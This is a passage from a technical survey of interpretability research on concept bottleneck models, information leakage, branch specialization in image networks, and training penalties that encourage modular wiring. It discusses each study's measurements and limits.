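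With the true labels for x and y, the answer is certain when the two agree, which happens half the time, and otherwise it is a coin flip. No classifier restricted to those labels can exceed 75 percent. The jointly trained model exceeded 90 percent. Either of its two units predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

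One remedy is to add a third, unlabeled unit to absorb the missing concept, z. Mahinpei and colleagues report that this unit did not reliably align with z, because its AUC averaged 0.4 with a spread of 0.4 between runs. But an AUC near 0 means that a unit tracks z with the sign reversed, and a spread that wide suggests many runs near 0 or 1. The third unit therefore probably did pick up z in many runs. The units labeled x and y still predicted z with an AUC of almost 0.7, so adding the third unit did not remove the information about z from them.

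Decorrelating the units doesn't confine each concept to its own unit either. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which aligns units with concepts and removes the correlations between units, and could still predict each of three digit concepts from every unit. Two uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. For example, a number drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square exactly.

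### Measuring leakage

The usual measures rely on mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | C) is the same reduction for someone who already knows C. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the units' values ĉ reveal about the answer to someone who knows the true labels:

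$$I(y;\, \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c,\, c)$$

Here H is the remaining uncertainty. In the odd-even example, the true labels leave one bit of uncertainty. A classifier that is right 69 percent of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits, so the two units leak at least 0.11 bits.

To estimate the two terms in general, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true labels and another on the labels together with the units' values, then compare how much probability each assigns to the correct answers. The leakage estimate is too high if the first classifier performs worse than it could, and too low if the second does. Some estimates on small datasets were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

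Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure mostly on synthetic data, where they controlled how much of the input the concept labels covered. Estimated leakage fell as coverage rose, most steadily when the classifiers were boosted decision trees. This is good evidence that the measure can rank models, but weaker evidence that its value in bits is accurate.

Other measures apply to one unit at a time. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two from earlier work. Leakage between concepts occurs when unit i reveals more about concept j than the true label of concept i does, or I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). This comparison allows for real correlations. If birds with black wings usually have black tails, the wing unit should predict tail color, but only as well as the true wing label does. Task leakage occurs when unit i reveals more about the answer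 Y than the true label of concept i does, or I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

These comparisons show which unit leaks, which a measure for the whole layer can't do, but they can miss some leakage. A unit that often gets its own concept wrong loses some information about the answer, and leaked information may exactly offset that loss, leaving the two sides of the comparison equal. A fact may also be encoded in whether two units agree, so neither unit reveals it alone. The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues covers both cases.

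### Sufficient units that are not minimal

Why does training permit any of this? Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace it to the training objective. The concept loss rewards unit zⱼ for containing enough information to predict its concept cⱼ, which makes the unit sufficient. Nothing rewards it for being minimal, that is, for containing nothing more. In the extreme case, a unit could encode the entire input and still have a perfect concept loss. The missing requirement is

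$$I(Z_j;\, X \mid C_j) = 0$$

A unit should carry no information about the input beyond whether its concept is present. All photographs of black-winged birds must therefore produce the same distribution of values in the "black wings" unit.

Almudévar and colleagues enforce this with a penalty of a kind known as an information bottleneck. They add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit and give it a target of +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the unit's noisy value and the same noise centered on the target. For bell curves of equal width, this reduces to a squared distance:

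$$\text{penalty}_j = \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\big(f_j(x) - t(c_j)\big)^2, \qquad t(c_j) = \pm 3$$

where fⱼ(x) is the unit's value before the noise and γ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pulls all black-winged birds toward one point, and the noise hides the small differences that remain. If two photographs give 2.99 and 3.01, the difference of 0.02 is practically unreadable under noise of size 1. Tiny differences of this kind were what gave away odd and even.

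The test of the method left some attributes off the concept list, then measured the percentage of uncertainty about these attributes that the units removed beyond what the listed concepts explain. The datasets MPI3D and Shapes3D contain simple images of objects, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, concept bottleneck | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, concept bottleneck | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
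|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the task is to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts provide little information about it. The ordinary concept bottleneck was still nearly perfect at the task, so most of its accuracy came from leaked information, and that accuracy collapsed when the penalty removed the leak. The units' accuracy on their own concepts fell by at most half a percentage point. Information about attributes irrelevant to the task had also leaked. In Shapes3D, the units removed 20.6 percent of the uncertainty about orientation, and even the weakest penalty eliminated this leak.

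Leakage can matter even when the measured amount is small. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, leakage fell to 2.5 percent while accuracy stayed at 100 percent.

The results on photographs are much weaker. On CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty left almost all the leakage in place, and on CUB the improvement is not much larger than the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied images. Part of the difficulty comes from the condition itself. Suppose a photograph is too blurred to show whether a bird's wings are black. To satisfy the condition exactly, the unit would have to respond to this photograph as it does to black-winged birds and also as it does to all other birds, so it would respond to both groups alike and could not detect black wings. A unit can be both exactly minimal and useful only when the input determines the concept,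 and on CIFAR-10 the units agreed with only 85 percent of the concept labels.

The penalty made interventions more reliable. In ordinary concept bottleneck models, the error sometimes rose when Almudévar and colleagues corrected many concepts. Models with a weak or medium penalty generally improved the most from corrections. On AwA2, where little information leaked in any model, the methods performed about equally.

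### Hard units and concept embeddings

Rounding the units before passing them to h is a simpler way to block the leak. Almudévar and colleagues included two models that do this, whose accuracy on MPI3D and Shapes3D was 24 and 30 percent, about the same as with the strongest penalty. Leakage in the layer before rounding was roughly as high as in an ordinary concept bottleneck, so the extra information was still in the network, but most of it could no longer reach the answer.

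Some information can still pass through the units' errors. If a unit wrongly indicates black wings mainly for one species, h can learn to identify that species from the error, and joint training rewards g for such errors. Independent training does not, because it trains h on the true concept labels.

Rounding also discards real uncertainty about a concept, and that uncertainty can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept cannot be determined for one of the two classes, so uncertainty about the concept identifies the class. Soft units gave an accuracy of 99.7 percent and hard units 51.9 percent. As a compromise, they ran g many times with random neurons switched off, rounded the output each time, and averaged the results. This gave 95.2 percent, while accuracy in the odd-even test stayed at 50.2 percent. The compromise works because scores of 0.002 and 0.0001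 both round to zero in almost every run, whereas a score near one half rounds to zero in some runs and to one in others. They tested it only on handwritten digits and on points in a plane.

Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with more numbers, typically a vector of 16. This vector is a mixture of a "present" vector and an "absent" vector, weighted by the predicted probability. The model computes both vectors from the input, so they can carry much more information than the concept itself. In tests by Almudévar and colleagues, leakage in these models was 43.2 percent on MPI3D and 27.2 percent on CIFAR-10, well above that of the ordinary concept bottleneck. On the other three datasets, leakage was about the same in both kinds of model. An intervention switches the mixture entirely to one of the two vectors, but that vector also depends on the input, so any information that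 leaked into it remains.

### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga regards this as an advantage. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model without "scales" on its list can't reliably recognize reptiles from the other concepts. Users seldom accept a large loss of accuracy in exchange for an explanation. If the task needs information that the list lacks, that information still has to reach h, so the sensible aim is to control leakage rather than eliminate it.

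The paper calls leakage benign when each concept's representation splits into a part that interventions overwrite and a remainder that they leave alone, and two conditions hold. The remainders together must contain everything relevant to the answer that the concept labels lack. The overwritten part must tell h as much about the answer as the true label would. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this second condition localization, but it is weaker than having a complete and pure module, because it concerns only information about the answer. To encourage benign leakage, the paper adds a training loss, which is the error on the task after all concept units have been set to their true values:

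$$L_{\text{int}} = L_{\text{task}}\big(h(c,\, r(x)),\, y\big)$$

where r(x) stands for the free part of the layer.

The main test used 22 of CUB's concepts. One model had 22 labeled units and 500 free ones and was trained with the additional loss. The comparison model had only the 22 labeled units and was trained independently, which keeps leakage low. The leaky model with free units identified 73.3 percent of the birds correctly, while the comparison model identified 47.6 percent. The labeled units detected their concepts about equally well in both models, with an average AUC of 0.937 in the leaky model and 0.939 in the comparison model. The leaky model also benefited more from corrections.

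Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the two models use the concepts by listing, for each species, the five units with the largest weights in h. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in both models, almost as many as in two low-leakage models that differed only in their random seed (4.45). Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.01. The leaky model was at least as good by the measures researchers normally use, so Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that many claims about lost interpretability are unfalsifiable, because the people making them never specify what measurement would count against them.

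That is a fair complaint about the word "interpretable", which many papers leave undefined. It doesn't apply to the claim that a unit carries only its own concept, because that claim can be tested and is often false. The experiment did not test whether each of the 22 labeled units carried only its own concept.

The comparison of weights is also weaker than it looks. Five hundred small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and free units can have large effects through small weights because their values have no upper limit. The leaky model gained 26 percentage points over a model with the same labeled concepts, so the free units must decide the answer for many birds. An explanation in terms of the 22 concepts can be correct about those concepts and still omit the reason for a particular answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that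 a model without leakage can't explain more with the same incomplete list.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga, examined whether benign leakage makes interventions safe. It proved that corrections can do unlimited damage even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost exactly.

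The construction has one known concept C and one hidden factor U, each 0 or 1, and the answer is, for example, C + 10U. The free unit stores 1 if U differs from the predicted concept and 0 if they are equal, and h recovers U from the free unit and the predicted concept. Suppose that C and U are both 1, so the answer is 11, but the model wrongly predicts 0 for the concept. The free unit then holds 1, h correctly computes that U is 1, and the output is 10. If a person then corrects the concept to 1, the free unit still holds 1, so h computes U as the opposite of the concept, which is 0, and outputs 1. The correction increases the error from 1 to 10, and a multiplier larger than 10 would increase it further.

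This refutes the idea that the two conditions guarantee safety, though Espinosa Zarlenga had already cautioned that no property of the representation alone can guarantee it, because the outcome also depends on h. The experiments matter more, since they test the training loss that the earlier paper recommends. Verghese and colleagues trained models on CUB with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Once all 50 concepts were correct, the additional loss had worked as intended, turning an average increase in task error of 0.0198 into a decrease of 0.0019. But in 91.2 percent of the sequences, the error was still higher at some point than before any correction. These intermediate points are what matter in practice, because people usually correct only a few concepts.

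Most of the harm was slight. Any increase in task error counts as harmful, and the worst intermediate increase averaged 0.0054. If the task error is the usual cross-entropy, an increase of that size typically lowers the probability of the correct species by about half a percent of its value. The result shows that not every correction is guaranteed to help, but it doesn't show that corrections are generally dangerous.

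As a remedy, Verghese and colleagues also propose sampling a set of corrected concepts during training, correcting one more, and penalizing the model if the task error rises. Together with the earlier loss, this penalty reduced the worst increase to 0.0004 and the share of harmful sequences to 51.4 percent, while species accuracy stayed at about 78 percent. The labeled units became slightly less accurate than in a model with neither loss. Corrections did more harm when the concept list left more of the task unexplained, which is also when Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage necessary.

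### What a label still guarantees

Purity is the property these layers most clearly fail to guarantee. A unit can predict its concept almost perfectly and also encode other concepts, the answer, or details irrelevant to both. This undermines the usual interpretation of an intervention, because overwriting the unit may erase or contradict information unrelated to its label.

Training doesn't guarantee that information about a concept stays in its assigned unit, even when every concept has a unit. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave their model a unit for each of the three concepts x, y and z, each unit predicted its own concept with an AUC above 0.999, but it also predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65, although the three concepts are independent. Overwriting the unit for x therefore leaves some information about the old value of x in the units for y and z.

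Even with leakage, a labeled unit still contains its concept, to the accuracy measurable on labeled data. In a model without free units, the answer also still depends on the input only through the layer, so the layer as a whole is a real bottleneck even though its individual labels are unreliable. Hard units with independent training come closest to matching their labels, but they reduce accuracy by an amount that depends on how much the concept list omits. Corrections can be useful in a leaky model too, but this has to be tested for each model, with the small numbers of corrections that people make in practice.

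## Separate blocks and branches

In a concept bottleneck model, one network computes all the labeled units, so nothing keeps information about wing color out of the unit for beak shape. A stricter design gives each part of the network its own weights and leaves out the connections between parts.

### A matrix in two blocks

Take a layer with four inputs and four outputs, and fix half of its weights at zero:

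$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1\\ y_2\\ y_3\\ y_4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2&1&0&0\\ -1&3&0&0\\ 0&0&1&4\\ 0&0&2&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x_1\\ x_2\\ x_3\\ x_4\end{pmatrix}$$

The first output is 2x₁ + x₂ and the third is x₃ + 4x₄. Raising x₃ from 0 to 100 changes y₃ and y₄ but not y₁ or y₂. A matrix with this pattern of zeros is block-diagonal. ReLU acts on each number individually, so it keeps the two groups separate, as does another block-diagonal layer. A stack of such layers amounts to two networks side by side, called branches, which stay independent until a later layer takes input from both.

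A block-diagonal matrix restricts which numbers a layer can combine, but it can have full rank, so unlike a low-rank channel it doesn't have to discard information. In a purely linear network, the choice of axes within each block is still arbitrary, which is what makes a low-rank channel hard to read, but the axes can't mix numbers from different blocks. It therefore makes sense to ask what a whole block carries, even if there is no definite answer for a single number within it.

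The zeros don't determine what each block represents. If x₃ and x₄ are copies of x₁ and x₂, both blocks can learn the same function, or they can split the computation in a way no person would have chosen.

### AlexNet's two graphics cards

The best-known case of this kind is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its designers split the first two layers into two branches so that the network could run on two graphics cards, and the branches couldn't communicate until after the second layer. Both branches received the image, and nothing in the training required them to differ. Yet the first layer of one branch learned black-and-white Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle, and the first layer of the other learned to detect broad areas of color.

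Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that this split recurred when researchers retrained AlexNet, divided the early layers of other architectures in two, or trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of the usual ImageNet.

Voss and colleagues also counted neurons in InceptionV1, a classifier in which most layers have four parallel branches. In the layer mixed3b, the branch with the widest filters (5×5) has 96 of the 480 neurons but contains all 30 that respond to curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes. The probability of this by chance is below 1 in 10²⁰. In the layer before it, the 5×5 branch has 32 of 256 neurons and contains all nine that distinguish color from black and white. The researchers presumably chose these categories after looking at the neurons, which exaggerates how unlikely the result is, but not by a factor of 10²⁰.

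Judging by single neurons, the 5×5 branch in mixed3b is complete for curves, but it is not pure, because it also has many detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur. Counting neurons can miss features that several branches represent jointly, a problem that the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, calls cross-branch superposition. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) checked for this by training a sparse autoencoder on all the branches of mixed3b together. Curve detectors were again among the features most concentrated in the 5×5 branch. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) also reports specialization in the 5×5 branches of the next five layers.

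The InceptionV1 counts don't establish that the separation itself causes specialization, because the 5×5 branches differ from their neighbors in both filter width and size. Wide filters may simply suit curves better. Voss and colleagues reply that the 5×5 branch one layer earlier specializes in color, although the two layers contain fairly similar features. So filter width isn't the whole explanation, but it may be part of it. In AlexNet's later layers, they saw only dozens of small neuron clusters that were hard to distinguish from noise. Their evidence that curve branches recur in other networks is anecdotal. They also didn't ablate any branches, so the counts don't establish causal use.

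InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers are not divided into branches, so Voss and colleagues looked for the main patterns in how neurons in the first connect to neurons in the second. The strongest pattern separated color from black and white, and the second strongest seemed to follow frequency, meaning how fine the detail is. They then trained a small network with four branches in its first layer. These became a high-frequency black-and-white branch, a mid-frequency branch that was mostly black and white, a mid-frequency color branch and a low-frequency color branch. Apparently, branches tend to divide where connections would have been weak anyway. The training images therefore largely determine what goes into each branch, although the designer chooses how many there are.

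### Why identical branches grow apart

Branches can specialize even when they have the same architecture and the same input. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, explain this for networks that add up the outputs of their branches, f(x) = v₁(x) + … + v_M(x). The gradient for a weight w in branch k, which determines how training changes that weight, has two factors:

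$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \left(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial w}\right)^{\!T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial f}$$

The first factor measures how strongly this weight affects its own branch's output. The second depends on the error of the combined output and is the same for every branch. Branches that are more sensitive to an example therefore receive larger corrections from it. Once the sum is correct, the error is zero and no branch learns more from that example, so small random differences between branches at the start can grow into a division of labor.

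Brokman and Gilboa trained 16 small branches of 80,000 parameters each to sort photographs into ten classes. Some branches contributed almost nothing, and others contributed mainly to certain classes. But branches also specialized in different images within the same class. One branch was most confident about close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another about whole-body shots of the same animals. Labeling either branch "horses" would be inaccurate, because each also favored other animals and favored only some views of horses.

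### How many links undo the separation

These branches exchange nothing until they rejoin, whereas the two digit-reading modules of Béna and Goodman exchange information as they work. Each module is a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every time step. Together they have to return one of the two digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. (The published version asks for two answers, one under this rule and one under its reverse, to keep the task balanced.)

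The structural score Q follows from counting connections. Each module of n neurons has n² internal connections, and a fraction p of the n² possible connections runs in each direction between the modules. A share 1/(1 + p) of all connections is therefore internal, compared with one half in a randomly rewired network, and Q is the difference:

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

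For the published version's modules of 25 neurons, this gives:

| Connections in each direction | Share of possible connections | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 100% | 0 |
| 69 | 11% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.498 |

Specialization rises sharply near the maximum Q partly because the last fifth of the Q scale covers the whole range from 69 connections down to one. Béna and Goodman also plot specialization against the share of connections on a logarithmic axis, where the relationship is clearer. The exact threshold depends on the measure. The earlier version's threshold of Q = 0.49, or 1 percent of connections, applied to only two of its three measures. The third measure, based on finding the 5 percent of weights that best solve one subtask and counting how many lie in each module, already rose substantially from about Q = 0.4.

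A few links can have a large effect because a single connection can carry more than one bit at every time step, and that information then spreads to other units. If the 4×4 matrix above belongs to a recurrent network and we add one nonzero weight from unit 3 to unit 2, unit 3 affects unit 2 after one step and unit 1 after two. After three steps, unit 4 also affects unit 1. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that structural modularity leads to functional modularity only if paths of several steps also stay within module boundaries. Training also gives the network no incentive to limit the exchange to the one bit that the task requires. Accuracy in Béna and Goodman's task rose with the number of links, so the network benefited from using them.

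The published version measures specialization in three ways:

- **Probing:** a separate network learns to recognize each digit from one module's state.
- **Ablation:** a new readout learns to recognize each digit from both modules, and the researchers then mask one module and measure the loss in accuracy.
- **Correlation:** the researchers hold one digit fixed, vary the other and measure how similar a module's states remain.

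They rescale each score so that 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, then subtract a module's score for one digit from its score for the other. For example, if a module's probe recognizes the module's own digit 95 percent of the time and the other digit 30 percent of the time, the difference is 0.94 − 0.22 = 0.72.

All three measures showed the same trend, but none directly tests whether the network uses information about a digit to perform its original task. Even the ablation measure uses a readout trained afterwards, so it shows only where that information is available.

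The measures also treat each module as a unit, so they can't detect separate computations that run across both modules. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied undivided recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. They looked for two parts such that removing either one harms only its own task, and scored the separation with an index. In a network with tanh, an activation function that levels off at −1 and 1, groups of neurons scored 0.00. After a learned rotation of the activations, the parts scored 0.37, and after a more general linear transformation they scored 0.47. Two computations can therefore be partly separable even though almost every neuron takes part in both. Béna and Goodman's results show that specialization by module is rare in densely linked networks, but the two digits might still occupy separate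 directions that cross the module boundary.

### Separable inputs, limited resources and timing

Béna and Goodman then varied the task and the architecture to find out when modules specialize. Specialization disappeared when the two digits were often the same, because recognizing one digit then revealed much about the other. Natural data contain many such correlations (horses often appear against green backgrounds, for example). Modules specialized more strongly when they received letters instead of digits, with a different set of letters for each module.

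Limiting resources also increased specialization, but which resource mattered depended on the modules' inputs. If each module received only its own digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of links. If both modules received both digits, it depended on the number of neurons, and modules specialized only when they were too small to recognize both digits alone. Narrowing each module's output to five neurons also increased specialization. Giving the modules separate outputs reduced it, because the network used the output of whichever module was more confident. Often the same module's output was always used, so that module had to recognize both digits.

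Independent subtasks don't guarantee specialization. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* trained a recurrent network, divided into two groups of neurons, on a memory task with two independent channels. The network's responses mixed the two channels unless training penalized the information that the groups shared.

Specialization can also change while a network processes a single input. When the modules had many links between them, specialization collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. It then fell no further if the images stayed the same, but kept falling if they were noisy, because each time step brought new information. In another experiment, the digits appeared at random times. While only one digit was visible, both modules came to represent it. When the second appeared, each module shifted to representing its own digit, and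 then specialization declined again. A label based on a probe at one time step may therefore be wrong a few steps later.

### When a module sees too much

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) derives a strict version of the condition on inputs for linear networks with one hidden layer. One of its datasets has eight objects with three features (large or small, square or circle, red or blue), each coded as +1 or −1. Each object also has an identity label, an input that is nonzero only for that object. Some outputs depend on one feature, such as size, and others are specific to an object.

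The network can compute the size output from the size feature, which also works for new objects, or memorize it from the eight identity labels. Gradient descent from small starting weights does some of each. With n features and k copies of each label of strength r, the fraction that comes from the feature works out to

$$\frac{2^n}{2^n + k r^2}$$

With three features and a single label of strength 1, this share is 8/9, and memorized labels contribute the remaining 1/9 of the output. With three copies of the label, they contribute 3/11. This contribution would be missing for a new object, because its label has no trained weights.

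Jarvis and colleagues call a mapping systematic only if this contribution is zero, and they prove that an undivided network never achieves this on any of their datasets. Separate hidden layers for the two kinds of output aren't enough, because the module for the feature outputs still receives the labels. Both the inputs and the outputs must be completely separated. This separation also lets the module learn from fewer examples. Learning the full mapping requires all eight objects, while a module that receives only the features can learn its part from three suitable ones, and four chosen at random are enough 91 percent of the time.

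The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because any dependence on the labels counts as failure. With ten features and one label, the labels' share under the formula is only 1 in 1,025. Exact specialization requires someone to divide the data perfectly in advance, but a network may come close without such a division.

Jarvis and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks on images of three handwritten digits in a row. The networks had to identify each digit separately and assign the whole number to one of 1,000 classes. A network with two parallel sets of convolutional layers, one for each kind of answer, generalized almost perfectly on the separate digits. An undivided network with the same number of filters did worse, because learning the 1,000 classes interfered with learning the digits. Both sets of layers received the same image, so the experiment supports separating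 the outputs but doesn't test whether the inputs must be separate too.

### Learned and given assignments

In these experiments, the researchers decided which module served which output. Mittal and colleagues tested whether training can find a good assignment on its own. In their simplest task, the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a rule index c, and the answer is α_c x₁ + β_c x₂. They compared four designs. The first is one large network. The second has one module per rule and learns from the whole input how much weight to give each module. The third also learns these weights, but from the rule index alone. In the fourth, the researchers assign each rule its own module. They trained about 20,000 models with 2 to 32 rules, including versions with attention and recurrent modules.

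To see how the modules divided the work, they measured collapse, which means that some modules go unused, separately from specialization. With R equally frequent rules and R modules, where p(m) is module m's average share of the activity, two of their scores are

$$C = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m), \qquad S = 1 - \frac{I(\text{module};\,\text{rule})}{\log R}$$

Lower is better for both. Three cases with four rules illustrate why both scores are necessary:

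| Division of work | Collapse C | Lack of specialization S |
|---|---|---|
| One rule per module | 0 | 0 |
| One module idle, another handling two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributing equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |

The given assignment performed best in most comparisons, and its advantage was largest with many rules. Learned assignments usually beat the single large network, though often only slightly. Collapse and poor specialization both worsened as the number of rules grew. Restricting the choice of modules to the rule index helped, but performance was still well below that of the given assignment. With only a few rules, the single network did about as well as the others or better.

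This is stronger evidence than a failure on natural data would be, because the rules were separate, there were enough modules, and new training data never ran out. The learned designs could also have represented the perfect assignment, which would have reduced their error, but training still didn't find it. So even when the data contain the right division and a network can represent it, the designer, a training penalty or a better routing method may have to direct each part of the data to a particular module.

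The zeros in a weight matrix only keep the blocks separate, so any division by concept has to come from the data or the designer. In a language model, sending only Spanish text to one block would keep English out of it, but someone would first have to sort the text. The block would also still learn about Spanish cooking along with Spanish grammar.

### Blocks inside a language model

Keeping the blocks separate is also difficult in a transformer. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) divided the activations of small language models into one channel per attention head and used block-diagonal matrices to keep the channels separate. They had to change the layer normalization too, because the standard version computes its statistics over the whole vector, which mixes the channels. Making the attention outputs and the MLPs block-diagonal raised the validation loss, a measure of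 prediction error, by 7.9 percent. Doing this only to the attention outputs raised it by 3.3 percent.

In the version with restricted attention, one head partly specialized in working out what a pronoun or description refers to. It attended most strongly to the correct earlier word in 48.3 percent of cases. In the unrestricted model, several heads shared this ability, at 25 to 30 percent each. But the MLPs in the restricted version still mixed all the channels. Every version also left the queries and keys unrestricted, and these determine which earlier words a head attends to. The 48.3 percent therefore measures a choice that could depend on information from any channel. The constraint applied to what the head copied from the chosen word. Kerce and Fox didn't remove the head to test whether the model needs it to interpret pronouns.

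## Training penalties that reward modular wiring

Block-diagonal layers keep modules separate by fixing some weights at zero. A gentler method leaves every weight free but makes connections between modules expensive, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, R(W)$$

Here R measures how far the weights W are from being modular, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Training keeps a connection between modules only if it lowers the task loss by more than it adds to the penalty, so the network is likely to become modular but can keep the connections between modules that lower the task loss most.

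It can also keep many weak links, depending on the form of R. If R grows with a weight's absolute value, the push toward zero is equally strong for large and small weights, and useless weights end up at practically zero. If R grows with the square, the push weakens as the weight shrinks, so useless weights become small but rarely reach zero. The difference matters because a few links were enough to undo specialization in Béna and Goodman's networks.

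### Cutting a network like a graph

One way to define R is to treat the neurons as points in a graph and the absolute weights as the thickness of the lines between them. A network is clusterable if a person can cut this graph into groups without cutting much thickness. Take a small layer with four inputs and four outputs:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&1&0\\1&2&0&1\\0&1&2&2\\1&0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Put the first two inputs and outputs in one group and the rest in another. The weights inside the groups add up to 7 and 8, and the four links between the groups add up to 4. The normalized cut divides the weight that crosses each group's boundary by the total weight attached to the group's neurons. An internal link counts twice in that total, once for each end, so the totals are 2·7 + 4 = 18 and 2·8 + 4 = 20:

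$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_i \frac{\text{cut}(X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}=\frac{4}{18}+\frac{4}{20}\approx 0.42$$

Two fully separate blocks would score 0, and 16 equal weights would score 1.

Researchers don't have to choose the groups in advance. A large network has too many possible groupings to try them all, but spectral clustering finds a good one using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights. The sum of that matrix's k smallest eigenvalues is a lower bound on the cut into k groups. These eigenvalues change gradually with the weights, so training can penalize them directly.

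Trained networks are typically more clusterable than untrained ones, and often more so than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Training multilayer perceptrons for clusterability raises it further with little loss of accuracy. But a network can be more clusterable than a random one and still be densely connected. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) split a layer of an ordinary image classifier into two groups, using a method adapted from Filan and colleagues. About 60 percent of the squared weight lay inside the groups, compared with 50 percent for a random split.

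Neither a low cut nor a low number of connections is evidence that a group of neurons has a describable function. In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues therefore treat local specialization as a second property that needs its own measurements.

### Charging for the length of connections

Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced, doesn't use groups at all. It places the neurons of each layer along a line, stacks the lines, and charges for every connection in proportion to its length and its absolute weight:

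$$R=\sum_{j,k} d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}| + y_*\sum_j |b_j|, \qquad d_{jk}=A\,|x_j-x_k|+y_*$$

Here x is a neuron's position along its line, from 0 to 1, A is the width of the layers, y\* is the distance between neighboring layers, and the b are the biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted sums. If A is 0, all connections have the same length and this is the ordinary L1 penalty, which makes networks sparse but not local. Several experiments used A = 2 and y\* = 0.5. With these values, the penalty per unit of weight is 0.5 for a connection straight up and 2.5 for one across the full width, so placing neurons that work together near each other lowers the penalty.

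Gradient descent has trouble moving a neuron that starts on the wrong side, because it would first have to dismantle the neuron's connections. Every 200 steps, the method therefore takes the neurons with the most total weight and swaps each one, along with its connections, with whichever neuron in its layer shortens the connections most. Swaps don't change the function the network computes, so part of the resulting tidiness comes only from rearranging the neurons.

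| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Brain-inspired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two formulas with separate inputs | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Three formulas that share terms | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| A formula with an intermediate step | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Separating two crescents of points | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations of four objects | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
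| Linear regression from one example in the prompt | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The losses stay small, though one grows elevenfold. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these are all toy problems. Most of the networks trained within minutes on a laptop processor.

The formulas provide the best evidence that the learned structure is meaningful, because the right decomposition is known. In the first task, one output depends only on x₂ and x₄ and the other only on x₁ and x₃, and the trained network split into two matching parts. In the second, the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and the three neurons still active in one layer corresponded to the three squares. In the third, the only active neuron in one layer closely tracked the quantity under the square root. Liu and colleagues chose these formulas because they have modular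 structure, so the results show that the method can find such structure where it exists.

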